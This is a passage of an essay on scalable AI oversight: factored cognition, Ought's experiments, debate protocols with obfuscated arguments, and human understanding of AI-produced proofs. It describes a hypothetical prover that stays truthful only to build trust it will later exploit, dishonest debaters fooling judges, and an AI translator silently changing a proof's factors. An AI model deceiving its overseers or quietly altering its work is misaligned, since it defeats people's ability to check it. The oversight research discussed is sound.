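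This works because there are few numbers to try. If the two constraints together suggested a new idea, someone might have to see both to think of it, as with the detective novel whose halves went to different readers. Christiano suggested replacing such insights with a search through possible solutions. But a powerful search could also find a wrong solution that convinces the people checking it, so the tree must be able to judge solutions reliably. This is less demanding than having to invent them, but still difficult.

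He also claimed that anything people can formalise, including calculus, can be spread across many people. That seems true of storing a theory and checking its consequences, but not of knowing which consequences to look for. Formal rules alone might leave people in the position of Yudkowsky's dog.

Christiano acknowledged that skills are harder to divide, an argument he credited to Wei Dai. A radiologist may be able to recognise a tumour only by looking at the whole scan, because that is how she learned. If twenty radiologists each saw one small square, they couldn't use that skill. Christiano replied that the tree can do without her skill as long as it can find a good way of learning from scans itself. It might then have to repeat years of learning, and this returns us to the original question of whether it can learn everything a person can.

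### Could the tree match Ramanujan?

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is famous for results that seemed to come to him in flashes. Later mathematicians have confirmed most of these results, but that doesn't mean they could have found them. If HCH is ascription universal, it should be able to dominate an automated theorem prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. A sceptic asked why careful verbal explanations should be able to reproduce that kind of intuition.

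Some of Ramanujan's flashes of insight are less mysterious than they look. Someone once gave him a puzzle about a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The house numbers below a certain house add up to the same total as those above it. If that house is number x and there are n houses, then x² = n(n + 1)/2, or (2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1. The solution in the required range is house 204 on a street of 288. The equation is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. Ramanujan said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction. An experienced mathematician could plausibly have seen that within a minute.

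Bruce Berndt, who has worked through the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, believes that Ramanujan worked out every step. If so, a tree of reasoners could perhaps reconstruct his methods. But an automated prover's intuition might be stored in millions of numbers, with no worked-out steps to reconstruct.

The tree might then trust the prover because of its track record. Suppose the tree checks the proofs of 1,000 theorems the prover claims and finds that all are true. That record fits "its claims are always true" and "its claims are true whenever we can check them" equally well. If the tree initially considers the first explanation three times as likely as the second, it will still do so after a million successes. It needs some other reason to prefer the first, such as simplicity. The difference matters if the prover is telling the truth only to earn trust that it will later exploit.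 To dominate the prover, the tree would have to know about that plan.

Taking the prover apart could reveal such a plan, but it could require much more computation than running the prover. Christiano assumed that HCH would need only a constant multiple of the other computation's budget. If the constant is 10, understanding a prover that takes a million steps requires ten million steps. If the requirement grows with the square of the budget, it is a trillion steps. A critic thought that it could grow even faster, because the tree might first have to discover a new theory explaining why the prover's methods work. A supervisor that needs a million times as much computing power as the system it supervises is of little practical use, even if it would eventually succeed.

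### If some reasoning cannot be divided

If some reasoning could not be divided into one-day pieces, that would be a problem for these ways of supervising AI. It wouldn't refute the repository argument, because mathematicians and physicists spend decades on their pieces and talk to one another constantly. Nor would it show that humans are cognitively closed to anything, because a person with enough time might follow the reasoning alone. The repository argument would face a serious problem if some reasoning took longer than a lifetime to learn and could not be divided even into lifetime-sized pieces, because no group of people could then reach the result by understanding the pieces and combining them.

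In one sense, people can divide any computation among themselves. Each could carry out one step of a Turing machine and pass on the tape. With enough people and time, they could run Ramanujan's imaginary successor or an AI that invents Hessian-free optimisation. If this counts as carrying out reasoning, the answer to Christiano's question is yes for any reasoning a computer can do.

But it would give the repository argument little support. The argument's first premise is that each expert understands a piece of the reasoning, and a clerk who knows only to replace a 1 with a 0 understands just a rule. The clerks also need a program, which must come from somebody else or from a search. Like the Tukanoans with their manioc, they would show only that a group can get results without understanding how.

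Real teams fall between these extremes. The bearing taker on the ship sometimes handles only digits, but he can look up and realise that a bearing points inland. He understands his piece to the extent that he can tell what it is for and notice when it is wrong. A tree of people who could all do this would be evidence for the argument, even if nobody saw the whole.

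## What happened when people tried to reason in isolated steps?

Christiano wanted to settle his dispute with Yudkowsky by experiment. Ought, a non-profit research organisation with Christiano on its board, ran several relevant experiments between 2018 and 2020. The experiments were on factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes as solving difficult problems by combining small contributions from people who don't know the big picture.

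### Relay programming

In autumn 2018 Ben Goldhaber, who led this project for Ought, asked volunteers to solve puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are six ways for 5 (4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1, 2+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1), but far too many to list for 100, so you have to find a rule and program it.

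The first volunteer had ten minutes to work on the puzzle, with a shared document for notes and a code editor. A second volunteer then took over the notes and code for ten minutes, and so on until somebody's program gave the right answer. Everyone could read the original puzzle, so only the time limit kept them from seeing the whole problem.

Ought reported that 98 people signed up in total. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, spent about 47 hours on them and solved four. The group averaged only about 70 minutes per puzzle, and the organisers expected one of these programmers to need between 20 and 90 minutes working alone. Fifteen of the puzzles had fewer than five attempts. Many relays therefore stopped before even a lone programmer would have been sure to finish.

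Notes were a problem too. One participant remembered opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but didn't say what to do next. In a few cases, reading took the whole ten minutes. The same participant made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. For the puzzle about sums, a job of this kind would be to program the rule

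p(n, k) = p(n, k − 1) + p(n − k, k),

where p(n, k) is the number of ways to write n as a sum of numbers no larger than k. The first term counts the sums that don't use k, and the second counts those that do. A programmer can finish this in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and that is most of the puzzle.

The longest relay had 41 turns, or almost seven hours of work. The puzzle was to count numbers that contain every digit and whose neighbouring digits differ by one, such as 9876543210. The program recorded which digits a number had used, but one line failed to record the first digit, so it would have rejected 9876543210 for not containing a 9. The mistake was still there when the last person finished. A test on ten-digit numbers would have exposed it, because only 9876543210 qualifies and the program would have found none.

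Ought listed writing such tests among the strategies that seemed to help, along with spending part of a turn simplifying the notes for the next person. People usually needed several attempts to get a feel for working this way, and few took part that often. They also differed in skill, and some could not have solved these puzzles alone.

Goldhaber later said the experiment showed little about the larger scientific question, because the puzzles, the teams or the software might have caused the poor results. Nobody had given the same puzzles to similar people working alone. A better experiment would also have compared ten-minute turns with hour-long turns adding up to the same total. If the longer turns went much better, the time limit was the likely problem. People could also have returned to their own notes after a month, to see whether they did as badly as strangers, which would suggest that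 the notes were at fault.

Ought's other early experiments divided the work more strictly. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They split each question into smaller ones, and each person usually had 90 seconds to work on one. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought the time pressure might have made the task harder than necessary and became more optimistic about limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It expected the participants to learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected it had not yet reached the hardest part of factored cognition.

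### Judging a film review without reading it

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) limited what people could read. Someone at Ought read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the fullest version, quotations from the review supported several subclaims, which together supported the main claim. A second person who had read the review chose quotations that counted against each step.

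Each judge saw one step and never the review itself. The judge estimated either how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations for and against it, or how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Whether a step passed depended on how Ought combined the judges' estimates and where it set the pass mark. If four judges said 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, Ought could take the average, 25 per cent, or give the sceptics more weight by taking the lower quartile, 17.5 per cent.

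When the judges saw only the claims, they guessed correctly for 20 out of 51, so they had no useful opinions to begin with. With the fullest arguments, Ought could analyse 49 claims, of which 24 were true. At the best settings, the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the true ones. It was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting everything. However, Ought chose these settings after seeing the results. Under them, each step's score was close to the most sceptical judge's, and the pass mark was only 23 per cent. When Ought instead used the score a quarter of the way up from the lowest and a pass mark of 50 per cent, the method accepted nine false claims, rejected twelve true ones and was right less than 60 per cent of the time.

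The method worked when a false argument contained a step that looked weak on its own. Nine of the false arguments had a step whose quarter-way estimate was below 25 per cent, but only one of the true arguments did.

In eight of the nine false claims that the judges accepted, they had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. Its subclaims were that he discussed the film's politics and that he was excited the film was spreading. Each was reasonable, but he was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The person arguing against the claim could only quote the review, and no quotation could show that evidence linking his excitement to the politics was missing.

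Another false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could work this out from clues such as one character being a college graduate. But the clues were scattered over as many as 5,000 characters of text, and the person arguing against the claim had only 200.

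True claims also failed because the evidence for them was scattered. One review on Ebert's site praised a film by describing the small humiliations that a decent woman suffers before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence says much about how good the film is. A judge who sees only one sentence cannot respond to the effect of all of them, which is the radiologist's problem again. But mistakes by the people who built the arguments also contributed to eight of the twelve rejections of true claims, and some of those claims would presumably have been accepted if the arguments had been better made.

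When every step must pass, a sound argument is more likely to be rejected the longer it is. If each sound step passes 90 per cent of the time and the judgments are independent, an argument with four sound steps passes only 66 per cent of the time. Ought's judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

The difficulty of the subject can't explain these failures, because someone who had read the review could easily judge the claims. Dividing the work caused some of the failures by separating clues that people needed to see together. Ought's results provide little support for its hope that dividing the arguments further would help. Arguments with subclaims led to the right answer 69 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for simpler arguments without them. Ought could not tell whether this difference was real, and some judges of the longer arguments had more text to read.

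Ought planned larger experiments. Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, announced the earlier results online. The researcher Wei Dai later commented under the announcement that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find nothing more recent. By 2022 Ought was instead publishing tools for dividing work among language models.

### Obfuscated arguments

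Debate is meant to avoid the need to check every step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large piece of software while a second system looks for faults. The second system claims that one function gives a wrong result. The first defends it by tracing what the function does, and the second objects to one step of the trace. Eventually they disagree only about which version of a software library is in use, and a person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

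If each claim rests on ten smaller ones and there are six levels, the argument has a million smallest steps, but the judge has to settle only one of them. This works if an honest debater can always steer the debate towards a mistake.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems. The judges had to be careful thinkers but not good physicists, so the researchers accepted people who answered five out of five reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. When dishonest debaters found ways to cheat, the researchers changed the rules. For example, after some debaters used an ambiguous word and later chose whichever meaning suited them, the researchers brought in a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate to say what the word meant.

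They found no such fix for obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which each step looks sound. Both debaters know there is a mistake, but neither can find it.

Knowing that a mistake exists can be much easier than finding it. If 91 were prime, then by Fermat's little theorem, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't tell you that 91 is 7 × 13. A computer can quickly run a similar test on a number with hundreds of digits, but finding the factors may be impractical. A dishonest debater could claim that a number that fails the test is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and say that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims about the ranges is false, but not which one.

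Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might see through this particular trick, because looking for factors is so obviously harder than running the test. They also described a more general one. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. He picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues that

1. A is true, and
2. if A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first step is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. So exactly one step is wrong, but nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can defend each step similarly with a new statement, which gives four steps, one of them wrong. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, and still exactly one is wrong.

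The honest debater can then say only that each step has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being right, or about 99.9 per cent, while her opponent says that every step is certain. If she instead defends a true claim with an argument of 1,024 sound steps, all of them essential, she says that every step is certain, and he replies that there is a mistake somewhere, so each step is only 99.9 per cent likely to be right. The judge has to tell these two situations apart. Checking ten steps of the bad argument at random gives about a 1 per cent chance of finding the mistake, and a 90 per cent chance requires checking 922.

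The real debates came close to this. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the largest disagreement about any of the smallest steps was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. A judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

More time per step or better notes would not solve this problem. More people might, because 1,024 people could check one step each. But if each of them wrongly objected to a sound step 1 per cent of the time, they would raise about ten false alarms along with the real one, and specialists would have to sort these out. Mathematicians treat a long proof in roughly this way. Obfuscated arguments are therefore a bigger problem for methods that check only a small sample of steps than for groups that can check every step.

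An expert may have good reason to be suspicious but be unable to persuade the judge. Barnes, replying to a reader, imagined someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that a certain approach will get messy. The feeling may be right, but it comes from experience, not from steps a layperson could check. Writing out all the steps may not be possible either. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument that is short for an AI system can become far too long to produce in a form people can judge.

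### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose new rules under which the honest debater doesn't have to find the mistake. One debater, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right and loses the same amount if she is wrong.

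Suppose Alice is defending a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that his estimate is too low. Nine times out of ten, the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. One time in ten, it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she gains nothing on average from obfuscation. If she knew that all ten were true, she would gain 0.1 every time.

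The full procedure repeats this over several rounds. Alice's reward depends on whether Bob's new estimates agree with his earlier ones, except in the last round, when it depends on a human judgement.

Bob can exploit these rules when Alice is honest. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, he can again give each a 90 per cent chance while claiming that exactly one is false, which would leave the conclusion no chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 per cent wrong about any subclaim, so he loses little.

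Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance of error in its conclusion is at most ρε whenever the chance of error in each answer is at most ε. The argument with ten essential subclaims has ρ = 10, because ten separate 1 per cent chances of error can add up to 10 per cent.

Their example of a more stable argument concerns a drug that two thirds of published studies support. If there are 600 studies, 400 support the drug, and at least 100 of those must be wrong before the drug loses its majority. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, an average of four of the 400 will be wrong, so the chance that 100 or more are wrong is at most 4 per cent, even if errors tend to occur together. The argument therefore has ρ = 4, although it relies on hundreds of studies.

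Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. With five levels of ten subclaims, picking a path at random would find a single mistake about once in 10⁵ = 100,000 debates. With ρ = 4, the new method needs on the order of 4⁵ = 1,024 debates to give a useful signal.

If no stable argument is available, Alice loses even when she is right, so the method rejects some truths to avoid accepting falsehoods. This seriously limits its use in mathematics, where one wrong lemma can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They do not know how many important questions have stable arguments.

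The guarantee also has practical limits. The proof constructs Bob's estimates with a calculation that requires knowing the right answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not how to build him. Its upper limit on his effort also grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim, so every claim has to rest on only a few. The main theorem needed a repair because the original definition of stability contained an error. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error, and the July 2026 version contains their correction.

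### People as judges in 2025 and 2026

In most recent experiments with people, one person judges a question with help from AI systems, rather than many people dividing the reasoning. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an earlier experiment of this kind that used human debaters. Researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories that the judges had not read. The judges did better when they heard two opposing debaters than when they heard a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Their confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right. These results come from a single kind of task.

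AI debaters have since had some success with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, many of them starting with strong opinions. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3 per cent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), accuracy on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries rose from 41 to 58 per cent after a debate. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 51 to 58 per cent, but the reported p-value of 1.0 provides no statistical evidence for this.

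Both studies measured how much people improved on their own first answers. A harder test is whether a method beats asking a good AI system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested two simple methods and found no overall advantage for either. In their main experiment, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when those answers were wrong. In an earlier version of the study, *Confirmation bias* (2025), they wrote that they knew of no public test with human judges in which a method for supervising AI had beaten openly consulting a leading model. They also warned that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods.

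A person who can see all the steps may still miss the mistake. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked lists of what an AI agent had done and missed small errors with important consequences. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

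According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), it is still unclear which tasks people can usefully divide, and dividing a task can fail when the instructions for a piece are too vague or the piece loses its context. Ought's judges ran into the second problem in 2020, when they had to decide from a few words whether some "kids" were still at school.

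## What do people understand when a machine supplies the steps?

Ought's judges worked with pieces that other people had prepared. In mathematics, computers have supplied some of the pieces since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours.

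Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours, and considered the smallest such map. No country on it can have only three neighbours. If one did, you could merge it with a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, then restore the country in a colour its neighbours don't use. Mathematicians call an arrangement "reducible" if this kind of argument rules it out.

Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so it would be enough to show that all these cases are reducible. Alfred Kempe thought he had done this in 1879, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a list of larger arrangements, at least one of which has to appear. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, give the number as 1,936. For each arrangement, a computer examined the ways of colouring the ring of countries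 around it. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 essentially different colourings, too many to check by hand.

People understood the strategy and could explain it to one another, but nobody had followed every case. Gamburd (2026) reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that two years later Haken said the computer could print the whole proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, but asked who would want to see it.

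### Is a computer like a colleague?

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changes what a proof is. Mathematicians had expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person could go through one and see that it was right. For this proof they had to run a program and trust the result, so he thought they knew the theorem partly by experiment, as physicists know their results.

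Tymoczko imagined a community of Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, begins to announce results with proofs too long for anyone else to check. Simon has always been right, so the others start to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

Tyler Burge replied in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that relying on a computer resembles relying on a colleague. When you read a proof in a book, your eyes give you access to the argument, but what you see on the page isn't evidence for the theorem. Burge thinks a colleague's word can work in much the same way, because we are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source tells us unless we have a reason to doubt it. A computer can also pass on the results of reasoning, so someone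 who trusts it need not be treating the theorem as an experimental finding.

This is persuasive about knowledge. Emil, at the end of Hardwig's five-person chain, seems no worse off if a reliable program replaces one of the people before him. But a colleague can usually explain why her lemma holds, while the 1976 program could only output that a case had passed. The chain also now leads back to a calculation that no person has gone through, whereas Hardwig wanted it to reach somebody who has the evidence.

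Mathematicians gradually became more comfortable with such proofs. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes how people began to publish code that others could run, separate the computed lemmas from the conceptual argument, and add checks on the calculations. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas found a proof with only 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof assistant could check. The theorem is now much harder to doubt, but the known proofs still depend on a long list of cases.

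### What a formal proof certifies

A proof assistant such as Lean has a small central program, the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules of logic. If the kernel works properly, any formal statement whose proof it accepts follows from the axioms, but that statement may not be the one people had in mind.

Klowden and Tao illustrate this with Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. The theorem assumes that natural numbers start at 1. If an AI system let them start at 0, it could use 0³ + 1³ = 1³ to produce a flawless formal proof that the theorem is false. You can notice this mistake without understanding the real proof, so checking the statement can be far easier than checking the proof.

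*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) discusses Euler's formula that, for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. This is true of a cube (8 − 12 + 6), but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler had no precise definition that would exclude the frame. Mathematicians needed about another century to find one, and a computer could not have told them which solids they wanted the formula to cover.

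A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it is supposed to translate. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked an AI system to translate an incorrect proof into Lean. The proof claimed to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this gives −1 and the original gives 1. The system used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The formal proof was sound, but the written proof was still wrong.

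The kernel can have faults too. DeMillo and Lipton report that in the summer of 2026 people found several ways to make Lean accept false results, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. At least one independent checker missed the errors because it had the same flaws.

Even if none of this goes wrong, people still have to find out why the result is true. *The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) illustrates this with the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. Adding them up confirms that the total is 5,050. But if you write the numbers forwards and then backwards underneath, each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so the sum must be half of 100 × 101. Someone who has seen this can immediately work out that the first 200 numbers add up to 20,100, while someone who only checked the addition has to start again.

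### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow, along with 616,000 lines of Lean. In suitable units, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = Δu − ∇p + f and ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity of the fluid, p is the pressure and f is an outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. On the right, Δu is the effect of friction, which evens out differences in speed, and −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low. The second equation says that the fluid can't be compressed.

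Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer, and one version of its problem allows a smooth outside force. OpenAI's theorem concerns a fluid that starts at rest. The force on it never jumps or becomes infinite, yet the fluid's top speed goes to infinity as t approaches 1. According to Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, that speed is eventually at least

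c(1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2),

where c is positive and δ is between 0 and 1/200. Each time the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 100, this bound grows slightly more than tenfold.

Soon after the announcement, Gamburd wrote that he knew of nobody who had publicly claimed to have read the whole proof, though he thought people presumably could. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, have since written a two-part account meant to make the proof readable. Their account is the best evidence so far of what people can learn from a proof like this.

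The construction starts with a whirl that shrinks towards a point, thinning slightly faster than it shortens. Its speed grows as required, but it does not quite obey the equations, because in a ring-shaped region around the axis, momentum would have to move towards or away from the axis with nothing to carry it.

Small, rapid waves, which Lei and Ren call pulses, supply the missing transport. A wave can carry momentum even if it moves no fluid on average. Suppose the outward velocity and the velocity around the axis are both a cos φ. Each averages zero over a full cycle, but their product averages a²/2. The whirl amplifies each pulse and friction then damps it, so the pulse is brief and stays within a small region.

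Since the transport depends on a², it is the same for a and −a, and the main pulses can move momentum only in a limited range of directions. Later corrections may need other directions, so the proof leaves the main pulses unchanged and adds much weaker ones. If the main amplitude is 10 and the addition is −0.1, the square goes from 100 to 98.01. Twice the product of the two amplitudes contributes −2 to this change, and would contribute +2 if the addition were 0.1. The other 0.01 is a new but much smaller error, left for the next round. After enough rounds, the remaining error fades so quickly near the singularity that it can serve as the smooth force f.

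A reader of this account can answer questions such as why the theorem needs a force. The construction leaves an error, and the force absorbs it. Proving the theorem without a force would require eliminating the error completely.

Lei and Ren say they make no original mathematical contribution, but they changed OpenAI's proof and kept it sound, which is good evidence that they understood it. At the first matching step, they use all of the missing transport, where OpenAI uses only its leading part. They also work out the pressure once per round and skip OpenAI's intermediate calculations. And they point out that, in a simplified model, one of the conditions on the whirl is the same as an instability condition that Leibovich and Stewartson had already found.

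Their account is long, with more than 100 pages in Part II alone. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) also acknowledges the use of AI tools for drafting and polishing, so the papers don't show what the two could have done unaided. Still, this case supports universality, because they explained the machine proof in about two months, well within the twenty years we might allow mathematicians for each one.

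### Two proofs of one theorem

Bastounis and colleagues found slight differences between the written proof that Lei and Ren explain and the one that Lean checked. For example, one lemma estimates how rough the solution of a certain equation can be, given how smooth the input is. The written version needs control of four more derivatives of the input than of the solution, and the Lean version needs five.

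This is because the two versions sum different series over the points k of a two-dimensional grid. The written proof uses terms of about 1/|k|³, and the Lean proof uses terms of about 1/|k|⁴. Both sums are finite because the number of grid points at a given distance grows only in proportion to the distance. The functions in this lemma have derivatives of every order, so requiring a fifth derivative does no obvious harm. The Lean code also uses a different argument, and reaches a different bound, where the proof limits the effect of pressure far from the centre.

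Bastounis and colleagues argue that a successful Lean check does not show that the written proof is right, though they do not claim it is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the proof checked in Lean is not the one people have learned from. Readers of the written version still have to look for mistakes in it.

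Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating ambiguous mathematical text into a formal language is harder than any problem in a standard hierarchy of computational difficulty. No automatic translator can therefore be perfect for every possible text, but a few careful people can still compare one lemma with its translation, as the researchers themselves did.

### From 722 manuscripts to the Riemann hypothesis

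On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. DeMillo and Lipton say that these contain claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, that Lean had checked 162 of the manuscripts, and that OpenAI soon withdrew and revised several because of errors. That leaves 560 manuscripts for people to check. If two people spent a week on each, the total would be more than twenty years of work for one person. Thousands of mathematicians could share the work, but a week is very little time to learn a new argument well enough to teach it.

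DeMillo and Lipton mention reports that chosen experts now screen some of the manuscripts. They object that these referees know where the work came from and what verdict the company hopes for. This is a reason to be cautious about the verdicts, though specialists often know who wrote the papers they referee.

OpenAI has since made a larger claim. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. This is half of another Clay problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists confirmed on 10 November that the statement in the Lean code, which has about a million lines, corresponds to the problem. The physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page written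 proof, which had not been made public.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a note saying that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, which exist as Lean code. He admitted that he was not yet an expert on those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent certain the proof was correct.

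Reports differ on whether outsiders have checked the proof. That article says nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, while Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed with no outside force. It depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, and nobody outside the team had checked it.

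If the Riemann proof holds up, mathematicians will be able to use the result before anyone can explain it, just as the Tukanoans used their two-day wait without knowing why it worked. But unlike the Tukanoans, who had no record of manioc's chemistry to read, mathematicians can study every step of Alpöge's proof.

### Odourless proofs and dead ends

Klowden and Tao expected something like this before the September announcement. They say that an experienced mathematician judges a proof partly by its "smell". A good proof has a story that shows where the difficulty was, which idea overcame it and which parts are routine. The story even helps readers catch errors, because someone who knows what a calculation is for can often repair a wrong sign. A system trained only to satisfy a proof checker may produce what they call "odorless" proofs, which look well written and pass every test but offer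 little insight.

They don't conclude that people should avoid such proofs. They expect mathematicians to leave more of the checking to computers and spend more time on motivation and evidence. They also think software could help people see how an argument changes under different assumptions, which is the kind of question that tests understanding.

DeMillo and Lipton are much harsher. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton now call a verified proof that nobody can read "an intellectual dead end", because it conveys only one bit of information, verified or not. They challenge AI companies to choose one theorem and send someone to explain it and answer questions at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society.

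That would be an excellent test of whether anybody understands the proof. But one bit can be valuable. Many published results assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a proof would establish their conclusions without that assumption. DeMillo and Lipton reply that conditional results are sound mathematics either way, and that people rarely go back and remove the "if". This is true, but someone who wants to know how far the number of primes really strays from the expected number cares whether the hypothesis is true.

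They also treat a proof that nobody has read as one that nobody can read. Gamburd, who is as worried as they are, distinguishes the two. He compares an unread proof to a promissory note, because anyone with the training could ask to see the reasons, and an unreadable proof to an article of faith. He thinks the turning point will come when journals and prize committees accept unreadable proofs. By this standard, the Navier–Stokes proof is of the first kind, and Lei and Ren have begun to work out its reasons.

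Length is a poor guide to whether a proof is readable. Gamburd repeats an example from the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, in which a computer showed that a single axiom is enough to define a group. The proof is thirty lines long, but Venkatesh finds no two consecutive lines that a person can follow. Yu and Jia suspect that many machine proofs lack the structure people would need to summarise them. They may be right about some, but the Navier–Stokes proof evidently has such a structure, since Lei and Ren can describe its main ideas in a few pages.

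### Working a proof out again

A more hopeful view is that people can re-derive long machine proofs piece by piece, though Yu and Jia explain why nobody should try this one logical step at a time. They assume that a person reads 1,000 steps an hour, and they expect a complete formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups to need billions of steps. Reading one billion steps would take someone working 2,000 hours a year about 500 years. Five hundred people could do it in a year, but each would be in much the same position as the clerks running a Turing machine.

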